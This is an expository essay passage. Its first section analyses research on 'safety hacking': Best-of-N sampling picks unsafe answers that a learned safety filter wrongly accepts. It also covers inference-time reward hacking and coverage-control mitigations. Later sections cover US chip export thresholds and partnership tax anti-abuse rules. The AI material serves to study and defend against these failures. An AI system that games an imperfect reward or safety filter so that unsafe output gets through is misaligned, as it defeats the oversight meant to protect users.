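Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as *N* grows if *t* can rise with *N* so that *N* × *s*, the expected number of accepted safe answers above *t*, shrinks to zero while *N* × *u*, the expected number of accepted unsafe ones, grows without bound. This means that the very highest scores belong almost entirely to unsafe answers, which in statistical terms have the heavier upper tail. For example, the condition holds, however rare the unsafe answers are, if the true rewards stay within some range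 and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve that is wider for accepted unsafe answers than for accepted safe ones.

Small average errors in the filter and the reward model do not prevent the search from returning an unsafe answer. Suppose a model writes only two different answers, a safe one 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. The filter wrongly accepts the unsafe answer, and the reward model scores it slightly too high, just above the safe one. Both average errors are tiny because the unsafe answer is rare. But the system returns that answer if it appears even once among the samples, and 3,000 samples give it a 95% chance of appearing. If the unsafe answer were ten times rarer, both average errors would be smaller, but about 30,000 samples would give the same 95% chance.

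The average error weights each answer by how often the model writes it, but the result of the search depends only on which answer scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports a similar problem in systems with no safety filter. Huang, Block and colleagues measured a reward model's error as a mean square over the answers a model normally gives. They constructed cases in which the loss from picking the top-scoring answer grows with the square root of the product of *N* and that error. These worst cases show that the search can fail even when the average error is low, but not how often it does.

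### A toy problem with known answers

Wachi and colleagues first tested the mechanism in a simulation where they set the true values themselves. Each sampled candidate belongs to one of three classes:

| Class | Share of samples | True reward | Spread of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, accepted | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, accepted | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

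Among trials in which the system returned a candidate, the share in which that candidate was unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. The average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20, almost exactly the value of the unsafe class.

A rough calculation shows why. Out of 8,192 samples, the filter accepts around 3,200 safe answers, and the best of them typically scores about 1.5. It accepts only around 80 unsafe answers, but their scores vary so much more that the best typically scores about 2.6.

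Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the failure rate near its starting level at every *N*, so exposure to more unsafe candidates was not the cause. When the researchers gave both accepted classes an error spread of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by *N* = 32. Unsafe candidates still passed the filter, but their errors were no longer large enough to make up for their lower true reward. A spread of 0.6 for the unsafe class brought the failure rate at 8,192 samples back up to about 70%.

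### Two reward models, one set of answers

The language-model experiment used three public collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. After removing duplicates, Wachi and colleagues had 714 prompts for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, generated 256 answers to each. Meta's Llama Guard 3 was the filter, and accepted only answers to which it assigned a probability of harm of 5% or less.

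The reward model was Beaver, from Peking University. HarmBench's classifier served as a proxy for the true safety criterion, so safety hacking here means returning an answer that Llama Guard accepts but the HarmBench classifier labels unsafe.

The rate rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. Beaver's own scores also rose over that range. A second judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, rated the returned answers for being both safe and useful, and its ratings fell.

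The researchers then swapped Beaver for another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same. This time safety hacking fell to 6.8%. They also ran Beaver with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma. The table divides the failures at *N* = 256 into prompts where every accepted answer was unsafe and prompts where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one. The parts may not add up to the totals because of rounding.

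| | Llama Guard, Beaver | Llama Guard, Skywork | ShieldGemma, Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety hacking, *N* = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Safety hacking, *N* = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| No safe answer available | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answer outscored a safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Wachi and colleagues cite the growth of the last row as evidence of amplification. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure has to be zero when *N* is 1, since a single answer has no competitor. The figure also grew with Skywork, where the total fell. The comparison with random choice among the accepted answers is better evidence, and Beaver's failure rate exceeded that baseline by more as *N* grew.

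The rates also leave out prompts for which the filter rejected every answer. With ShieldGemma, that happened for 14% of prompts at *N* = 1 and about 1% at *N* = 256. If those prompts are counted as safe, the chance that a request produced an unsafe answer rose from about 10% to about 15%. Drawing more samples therefore also raised the risk by giving the model more chances to write something the filter would accept.

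Beaver's training probably explains its results, although Wachi and colleagues do not test this. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the question is how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete, well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Beaver learned only from the helpfulness rankings. Dai and colleagues trained a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings and used the two models together, with a multiplier like the λ in the last section. Wachi and colleagues' pipeline uses Beaver without the cost model, on prompts that nearly all ask for something harmful.

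Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Skywork-Reward-V2 on 26 million pairs of answers, and their paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, lists safety among the model's strengths. With that kind of training, a model can probably score a refusal above a fuller answer. In Wachi and colleagues' data, the highest Skywork scores went mostly to safe answers, while the highest Beaver scores tended to go to unsafe ones.

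An operator could not easily have predicted this from a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the standard test. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer tests, some of which involve picking the best of several answers.

### What "systematically" can mean

The Beaver and Skywork results are a real case of what the earlier example of 100 unsafe options showed, that the outcome depends on how reward is related to danger. The search systematically returns the highest-scoring answer that the filter accepts, but whether that answer is one the filter accepted by mistake depends on the reward model. Swapping the reward model changed the direction of the effect. So it is too strong to claim that optimizers systematically exploit a learned constraint without specifying what they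 are optimizing.

Mathematics problems, where a computer can check each answer exactly, show the same pattern. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They had three small models write 512 answers to each problem, then selected among the answers with one of two reward models, an older one called OASST or a small version of Skywork. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from taking the top-scoring answer out of 256 instead of a single answer.

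| Model writing the answers | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

OASST helped one model and hurt the other two, so whether a scorer helps can depend on which model's answers it ranks. The average OASST score of the selected answer kept rising with *N* in every case, even where accuracy had started to fall.

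*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true quality of an answer can change as a system searches harder for a high score on an imperfect measure. Quality can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. The second pattern is the familiar one, and it is easy to miss in testing because quality still improves when the search is small.

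Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that when a system strongly optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want, severe failure is plausibly the default, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. The Skywork result is evidence against applying this to every modest search, but it does not refute the argument, because picking the best of 256 answers is fairly weak optimization. Wachi and colleagues also warn that a favourable ranking up to *N* = 256 is no guarantee for larger *N*.

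Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the accuracy of each *N* from one checked answer per prompt. When they tried this method on Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where any *N* above 1 does harm, choosing the *N* with the highest estimated accuracy made results worse in 73% of repetitions. The winner's curse therefore also affects the choice of *N*.

A more careful rule, which raised *N* only when the data supported an improvement with high confidence, cut the figure to 14%. But at *N* = 256 the 3,973 checked answers carried about as much information as 25 would, because few of them were the kind of answer that a large search selects. A breaking point can be found in advance if it comes early, but ordinary data provide very little information about a late one.

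### Limiting how far the search can concentrate

If amplification comes from concentrating on a few high-scoring answers, one remedy is to limit the concentration, which Wachi and colleagues call coverage control. It starts from the pool of accepted answers, in the proportions in which the model writes them. Each answer's ratio is the probability that the system returns it divided by its share of the pool, and the coverage coefficient *C* is the average of the squared ratio over the pool. A system that returns accepted answers at random from the whole pool has a *C* of 1, and one that returns them at random from the top tenth has a *C* of 10.

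Let κ be the unsafe share of the pool and *P* the probability that the system returns an unsafe answer. Then

|*P* − κ| ≤ √((*C* − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

This bound does not depend on *N*, so a system that keeps *C* fixed can sample any number of answers without weakening the bound. The bound also makes average accuracy useful again, because a filter with a small enough mean squared error has a small κ, provided it accepts a reasonable share of answers. With *C* fixed, a small κ guarantees a small *P*, a guarantee that simply selecting the top-scoring answer does not offer.

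To put this into practice, Wachi and colleagues adapted a method by Huang and colleagues and called the result constrained pessimistic sampling. It first clips extreme reward scores, then sets a cutoff and discards answers that score below it. It draws one of the remaining answers with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. As a parameter β increases, the draw goes from almost always taking the top-scoring answer to choosing almost at random.

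In the toy problem, with β at 1, the failure rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every *N*, while plain selection reached 99.96%. The guarantee is much looser, allowing a failure rate of up to about 34% with those settings. Lowering β to 0.02 raised the actual rate at 8,192 samples to about 15%.

Coverage control cannot correct for contamination. Even at *C* = 1, the system returns an unsafe answer with probability κ, because the method cannot identify which accepted answers the filter got wrong. The bound limits how far the failure rate can fall below κ as well as how far it can rise above it, which is a disadvantage when the reward model happens to favour safe answers. With Skywork at *N* = 256, constrained pessimistic sampling had a failure rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% from taking the top score. An operator who knew that the reward model ranked safe answers highest would do better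 to take the top score, but operators usually don't know this.

### An imperfect judge and a simple search

The language-model experiment judged safety with the HarmBench classifier, which is itself a learned model, so its results don't measure true safety directly. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the classifier with majority human labels on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Together with its overall accuracy of 90.1%, these figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless answers.

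That is more than the 9.1% that Wachi and colleagues measured at *N* = 1. The classifier's error rate on their accepted answers must be lower, perhaps because many of those answers are plain refusals. But a good part of the measured safety hacking could still consist of harmless answers that the classifier mislabeled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same classifier on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy on answers to direct requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote them.

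Wachi and colleagues used the same labels for both reward models, so a change of judge cannot explain the reversal. Labelling errors could still distort the result if Beaver tends to favour the harmless answers that the classifier wrongly flags, such as long and detailed ones. The ratings from gpt-5-mini make it less likely that these errors explain the whole reversal, but those ratings also come from a model. The direction of the Beaver and Skywork results is more trustworthy than the percentages.

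The mathematics applies only to *N* independent samples from a fixed model. It doesn't cover methods in which earlier scores influence what the model writes next, such as tree search or an agent that revises a rejected answer until it passes. Wachi and colleagues suspect that these methods amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, because they steer towards high scores, but their results don't establish or quantify this effect.

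## Chip export limits and the products designed to fit under them

Unlike the chatbot in the last section, which wrote its answers without knowing how the filter would score them, a chip company can read the government's limits before it designs a product. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It has defined those chips mainly by numerical limits, and Nvidia, the largest maker, has designed several products for Chinese customers that fall just under them.

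Officials wrote these limits by hand, so they are bright lines, not learned constraints. But they share a weakness with learned constraints, because officials care about what China can do with the chips, while the rules are based on a few figures on a specification sheet.

### Two conditions and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the first thresholds in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

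- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

BIS would presume that it should deny most applications. It wanted to limit China's access to computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance.

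The thresholds closely matched Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, which scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but links of 400 GB/s. It needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds. Under such a rule, a designer can give up whichever feature customers will miss least. Nvidia made the same change to its faster H100 to create the H800.

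There is a good case that the rule permitted the A800. Large models are trained on many chips that keep exchanging results, so link speed matters, and the A800's links were a third slower. The rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach the higher speed, but Nvidia said this was impossible with the A800. BIS also wanted some trade to continue, and later wrote that it had tried to avoid undercutting US technology leadership or interfering unduly with commerce.

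The case against the A800 is that slower links slow training much less than they seem to, because engineers can arrange the work so that chips spend less time waiting for each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which competed with leading American models in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already reached a similar conclusion in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it wrote that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones, though it did not name the A800 in that passage.

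If BIS had always intended to block chips with that capability, Nvidia exploited an error in the rule when it designed the A800. But in 2022 BIS had asked the public whether a broader or different scope was warranted, so it may not have settled on a limit yet. Researchers can't measure the intended limit of an export rule the way they can measure a simulated robot's true safety cost. They have to infer it, mostly from what officials wrote beforehand and did afterward.

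### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for any data-centre chip with a processing performance score of 4,800 or more, regardless of its link speed, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption. The National Law Review describes this as removing link speed from the test. BIS said in a reply to public comments that it had kept link speed in the test, but the revised thresholds do not include it.

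BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one chip scoring 4,800 with three small ones scoring 1,600 each. The density threshold for the strictest tier is 5.92, so a chip scoring 1,600 needs more than 270 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of that tier. Three such chips would need at least 811 square millimetres in total, nearly as much as an A100.

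A second tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, those scoring 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send them to China without an individual licence if they notified BIS first and the agency raised no objection within 25 days.

This left room for a chip scoring just under 2,400 with a density under 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, has a reported score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its links could run at 900 GB/s because the formula no longer included link speed. The table compares the thresholds with the chips' published or reported specifications. The last two rows cover a later rule and include the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

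| Rule | Limits | Chip | Chip's values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance 4,800 and links 600 GB/s | A100 | 4,992 and 600 GB/s | Licence needed |
| October 2022 | Same | A800 | 4,992 and 400 GB/s | No licence needed |
| October 2023 | Performance 4,800 | A800 | 4,992 | Licence needed |
| October 2023 | 2,400 with density 1.6, or 1,600 with density 3.2 | H20 | 2,368 with density 2.9 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
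| January 2026 | Performance under 21,000 and memory under 6,500 GB/s | H200 | About 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| January 2026 | Same | MI325X | About 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |

The H20 is easier to defend than the A800. BIS said it had changed the thresholds to control chips useful for training advanced AI, and the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance.

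But people also use chips to run models after training. To write each word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing performance. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's. As in the nearest unblocked strategy argument, the H20 kept much of its value through a feature the rule did not cover, its memory speed. Some of the dangers BIS listed, such as automatic target recognition, involve running a finished model. Whether the H20 defeated the rule's purpose therefore depends on how much weight one gives those dangers relative to the stated focus on training.

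In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence forum what she would do if a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that enabled AI work in China: "I'm going to control it the very next day." Taken literally, this would have made the numerical limits much less useful to exporters, because a chip could meet all of them and still lose its exemption overnight. The H20 did not require an export licence until 16 months later.

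### The case for staying just below the line

Under the 2022 rule, a chip's status depended on the highest figures its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Exporters could therefore check the status before signing a contract, and officials could check it without testing the chip in a laboratory. Companies could also plan products and sales around it.

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, and many asked for more precision. The formula didn't define "operations", so exporters could calculate a chip's score in several ways, and BIS rewrote it. The 2022 rule also covered any other item on the control list that met the performance thresholds. Exporters objected that this catch-all was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, and BIS replaced it with additions to nine named categories. One commenter warned that smaller firms, unsure what the rule required, would refuse legal sales.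 A vaguer limit can therefore deter legal sales even when nobody is trying to get around it.

A company that stays just below a threshold is also using the information the government gave it, much as Holmes allowed in *Superior Oil*. Another commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes reduced the need for new controls, and BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". After saying this, the agency could hardly call it misconduct when companies followed the rules as written. A threshold of 2,000 instead of 2,400 would have stopped the H20 but also blocked more trade, and BIS had to choose between a stricter limit and more trade.

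The argument is weaker when the company knows more than the regulator about which figures matter. A vehicle that slows from 80 to 60 km/h is less dangerous because speed is a large part of the danger. Link speed is only a proxy for training ability, and Nvidia probably knew better than any official how much a slower link would hurt its customers. If the measured figure falls while the capability that worries the regulator barely changes, the product resembles Superior Oil's consignment papers more than an honest effort to stay under the limit. This doesn't make the product illegal, but it gives the regulator a good reason to change the rule quickly.

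### Letters to Nvidia

BIS can restrict products faster than it can issue a new formula by sending one company a letter saying that certain products now need a licence. Nvidia disclosed such a letter in August 2022, before the public thresholds existed. The letter covered the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 on both processing performance and link speed. Nvidia therefore knew the general form of the limit before most other companies did. In October 2023 the government made the new rule take effect earlier for several Nvidia products, which left less time to ship them.

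In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 formula had included neither bandwidth nor link speed. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, which gives some idea of how much a company can lose by relying on a threshold that later changes. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments.

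### Case-by-case licences for faster chips

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence for both chips, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if they meet its conditions.

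The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing performance and more memory bandwidth. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April 2025, a rule with the same purpose would hardly have opened the way for the H200 nine months later. The policy probably changed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a statement released with the new rule that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A regulator's later decisions are therefore an unreliable guide to an earlier rule's purpose, because they can reflect a new view of the same danger or new priorities.

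The MI325X is less than 1% below the new performance ceiling, closer than the H20 was to its threshold. But AMD had launched the chip in 2024, and BIS chose the ceiling with that chip in mind. A product's closeness to a limit therefore doesn't show that the company designed it to fit.

BIS also made it harder to repeat the earlier redesigns. The new policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS issued the rule, and applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, so the seller's published specifications are no longer enough. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. The earlier thresholds applied to each chip separately and did not cap total shipments.

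These safeguards leave much to officials' judgment. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The decisions are also hard for outsiders to check because licensing records are normally confidential. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a special legal power to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

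Those approvals are a poor measure of how many chips China received. The records, dated May 11, describe the transactions as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes limited deliveries in August, after China's government had approved imports. Most of each buyer's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. EconoTimes also relays a report that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. China's limit, rather than the American one, therefore probably held these buyers back for much of 2026.

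### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company can also avoid the thresholds without a redesign by renting controlled chips in another country. In 2023, BIS noted that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It responded by extending licence requirements to more countries and asking cloud companies for advice on further rules.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rule. If there was none, any unlicensed sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies broke the existing rule rather than exploiting a loophole.

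In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the controls. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. These requirements depend on who uses a chip and where, so slowing the chip's links would not help a company avoid them.

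## Partnership tax: detailed rules and the anti-abuse standard laid over them

When Nvidia redesigned a chip to fit under an export threshold, American officials had to change the threshold or send the company a letter before they could stop the sales. Tax officials can sometimes deny a rule's benefit to someone who has already met all its terms. They do this with an anti-abuse rule, a standard laid over detailed rules that lets them disregard literal compliance when a transaction defeats the rules' purpose. US partnership tax shows why legislators want such a standard and why taxpayers complain about it.

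### A tax-free swap

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, uses an exchange of property through a partnership to compare rules with standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). In a version with made-up figures, Ann owns land worth $10 million that cost her $1 million. Ben owns shares in a private company with the same value and cost. Each wants the other's property. If they swap directly, each has a gain of $9 million and, at a tax rate of 20%, owes $1.8 million.

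They can get the same result in two steps:

1. Ann and Ben form a partnership. Ann puts in the land and Ben puts in the shares. Neither owes tax, because the law treats them as still invested in their property in another form.
2. The partnership gives the shares to Ann and the land to Ben, and then closes. Again neither owes tax, because partners can generally take property out of a partnership tax-free.

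Each provision makes sense by itself. Taxing the first step would discourage people from going into business together, and taxing the second would discourage them from breaking up a partnership that no longer works. But together, the two provisions turn a taxable exchange into a tax-free one. Tax lawyers call this a mixing bowl.

Ann can still be taxed on the gain, because her new shares have a cost of $1 million for tax purposes. If she sells them for $10 million, she will owe $1.8 million. But she can put off that sale for decades. If she dies before selling, her heirs can treat the shares' value at her death as their cost, and nobody ever pays income tax on the $9 million.

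### A list of rules or one standard

A legislator could try to stop this with a rule that Ann owes the tax if the partnership gives her land to another partner within seven years. The partnership might then give Ann the shares and keep the land, leaving Ben as practically its only owner. So the law needs a second rule, which taxes Ann when she takes out property that somebody else put in, and an exception for partners who take back their own property, since nothing has changed hands. That exception needs its own exception, because Ann could otherwise contribute an empty company, let the partnership put Ben's shares into it, and then take the company back.

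Alternatively, the legislator could write one standard, under which partners who use a partnership to exchange property owe the tax they would have owed on a direct exchange. This covers the empty company and versions nobody has thought of yet. It is much less helpful to two people who ran a real business together for four years, fell out, and want to know what they will owe if each leaves with the other's property.

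The United States adopted both detailed rules and a general standard. In 1984 Congress let the Treasury treat some contributions and withdrawals as disguised sales. In 1989 it began taxing transfers of one partner's contributed property to another partner within five years of the contribution. In 1992 it did the same for the contributing partner's withdrawals of other property, and in 1997 it lengthened both periods to seven years. The statute also contains the exception for partners who take back their own property, and the provision about companies to which the partnership has added property since the contribution. A partner who waits until the eighth year is outside the seven-year rules, but could still fall under the general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships that the Treasury issued at the end of 1994, which has no time limit.

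### Why rules grow more complex

Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to use, so Kaplow's cost argument favours rules for any law that people apply often. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 per use, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per use. The rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 uses. At a million uses, the rule costs $101 million in total and the standard about $1 billion. Millions of people apply income tax law every year, so on this reasoning most of it should be written as rules.

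Weisbach replies that a rule and a standard for the same subject are unlikely to be equally complex. Suppose partners take property out of partnerships in five common ways and 500 rare ones. The drafters of a standard can ignore the rare ones and leave courts to decide any that come up. Drafters of rules can't, because a transaction they overlook is still governed by the rules they did write. When the tax code had no provision for mixing bowls, its general provisions made them tax-free. To get every result right, the drafters would need 505 provisions, and advisers would have to check hundreds of them to be sure that a withdrawal that looked simple really was. In Kaplow's comparison, that raises the cost of both writing the rule and using it.

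Drafters could also leave out the rare cases and accept a few wrong results, but this makes sense only if those cases stay rare. Suppose that when Congress wrote the general provisions, one withdrawal in 1,000 was part of a mixing bowl, so a mistake about it hardly mattered. Once advisers notice that the mistake is worth $1.8 million to each owner, people who would have swapped directly start forming partnerships. Levmore (1999) writes in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, "Slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so." For the same reason, average accuracy was a poor guide to the safety filters discussed earlier.

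When a standard sits over the rules, drafters can leave more rare transactions out of the rules, and planners have less to gain from making those transactions common. Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, calls this combination the most cost-effective way to carry out tax law. The combination has not made American partnership tax noticeably simple. Congress lengthened the mixing-bowl periods three years after the Treasury issued its anti-abuse regulation, and the detailed provisions are still there. The provisions might have grown faster without the regulation, but nobody can observe that.

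Weisbach also objects that rules tend to produce sharper jumps than standards. Under the seven-year rules, a single day can decide whether Ann owes $1.8 million. Levmore points out that a jump can make people overcautious if they can't measure exactly where they are. A driver who faces a huge fine at 56 miles per hour and doesn't trust the speedometer may drive at 45. A partner counting days towards a deadline has no such doubt and can go right up to it.

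### How the partnership regulation works

The regulation lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recast a transaction if the partners used a partnership with a principal purpose of substantially reducing the present value of their combined federal tax in a way inconsistent with the intent of the partnership provisions. For example, the IRS could ignore Ann and Ben's partnership and tax them as if they had swapped directly. Because the test uses present value, it also covers schemes that only postpone a tax. At an interest rate of 5%, a $1.8 million tax bill due in 20 years has a present value of about $680,000.

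The regulation lists circumstances that may indicate abuse, such as a partner having only a nominal stake or protection against any loss, or nearly all the partners being related. None of these is decisive. The IRS looks at all the facts, usually in an audit some years later, and tries to determine what the partners intended.

It also works in only one direction. The IRS can decide that a swap through a partnership was really a direct swap, but Ann can't swap directly and later ask for the treatment she would have had with a partnership. Levmore defends this by comparing it to air travel. An airline may give away the seat of a passenger who reaches the gate less than 15 minutes before departure, but it owes that passenger nothing if the plane is late. The passenger probably doesn't value an equal promise enough to pay for it in the fare. Levmore likewise doubts that the average taxpayer would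 accept higher tax rates in exchange for a right to choose the best tax treatment afterwards. The comparison is less reassuring for a taxpayer who disagrees, because taxpayers can't switch tax systems as easily as passengers can switch airlines.

### Economic substance and Project Soy

The economic substance doctrine is related to the partnership regulation but broader. It denies tax benefits to transactions that accomplish nothing except saving tax. Judges developed it over many decades, starting with the Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* in 1935. In *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner* (2026), the U.S. Tax Court described the doctrine and the partnership regulation as coextensive.

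Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where it is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Holmes's permission to go as close to a line as one likes therefore still covers arranging a real sale to save tax, but not steps that have no other purpose.

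A 2026 decision by a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, shows what this adds to the rules. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company, had carried out a plan called Project Soy in 2018. It controlled a Belgian company, Telenet, and wanted to sell its stake to its own British parent. The sale would produce a taxable gain of $2.4 billion.

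Liberty Global and its advisers had found a gap in the tax law that Congress passed in 2017. That law let American companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries. It taxed many of the subsidiaries' profits separately, but only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. The company first used internal certificates and debts to create $4.8 billion of profits for Telenet on paper, then sold its stake on December 28. Because of the paper profits, it could treat the whole gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct it. At the end of the year, there was no American shareholder left to pay tax on those profits.

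Liberty Global searched the rules directly. Its tax staff called the gap a "last day of year rule/mismatch", and the plan went through sixteen versions. On appeal, the government didn't dispute that the final version complied mechanically with the tax code. Liberty Global had admitted that the first three of its four steps made no meaningful change to its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued that the doctrine wasn't relevant because forming companies and choosing how to classify them for tax are basic business decisions. In April 2026 the court rejected that argument by two votes to one, and Liberty Global lost its claim to a refund of nearly $110 million.

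The Treasury had already tried to close the gap in 2019 with a regulation that applied back to the start of 2018. Liberty Global followed the regulation in its original tax return, then filed an amended return and sued. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury hadn't first given the public a chance to comment. So in this case the standard closed a gap that the detailed provisions had left open and that the regulation couldn't legally close.

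### What makes a standard hard to plan around

Project Soy and the mixing bowl both depended on knowing in advance exactly what the law required. An anti-abuse standard makes that harder in several ways:

- **Its content comes late.** Liberty Global could check sixteen versions of its plan against the written provisions in 2018, but it couldn't check them against a court decision from 2026.
- **Uncertainty costs more when there is a penalty.** If losing means paying a fine on top of the tax, a taxpayer who can't tell where the limit is has a reason to stay well away from it.
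- **The result depends on purpose.** Two companies can take the same steps and owe different amounts, so a planner can't always escape by changing the steps.
- **Courts can adapt it.** A judge can apply the standard to a scheme that nobody had seen before, without waiting for Congress.

Levmore suggests that what he calls double blind lawmaking could give a rule some of the same protection. The government could announce a lower tax rate for assets held for a minimum period between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ends. Anyone who held an asset for five years would be safe, and everyone else would have to guess. Because the government would also have to fix the period before it saw what taxpayers did, it couldn't choose one just to collect more money. Levmore doesn't claim that this would clearly work better than an ordinary rule. If it wouldn't,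 he thinks taxpayers' adaptation to rules may be "annoying but not terribly inefficient".

Weisbach argues that tax planning is wasteful. When one person saves tax by planning, others have to pay more, and the work of the lawyers and bankers produces nothing of value to society. He thinks the government should aim to eliminate virtually all tax planning, except where doing so would cost too much.

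### Penalties and the gamble on an audit

The list describes a standard that officials apply and courts enforce, but a taxpayer may expect neither to happen. Peter Canellos, a tax lawyer to whom Weisbach's 2001 article responds, argued that the shelters of the 1990s relied on an "audit lottery". Buyers knew that a court would probably reject the shelters, but the IRS was unlikely to notice them, and a lawyer's opinion gave protection against penalties. Canellos proposed making taxpayers disclose their shelters and increasing the penalties, without changing the underlying law.

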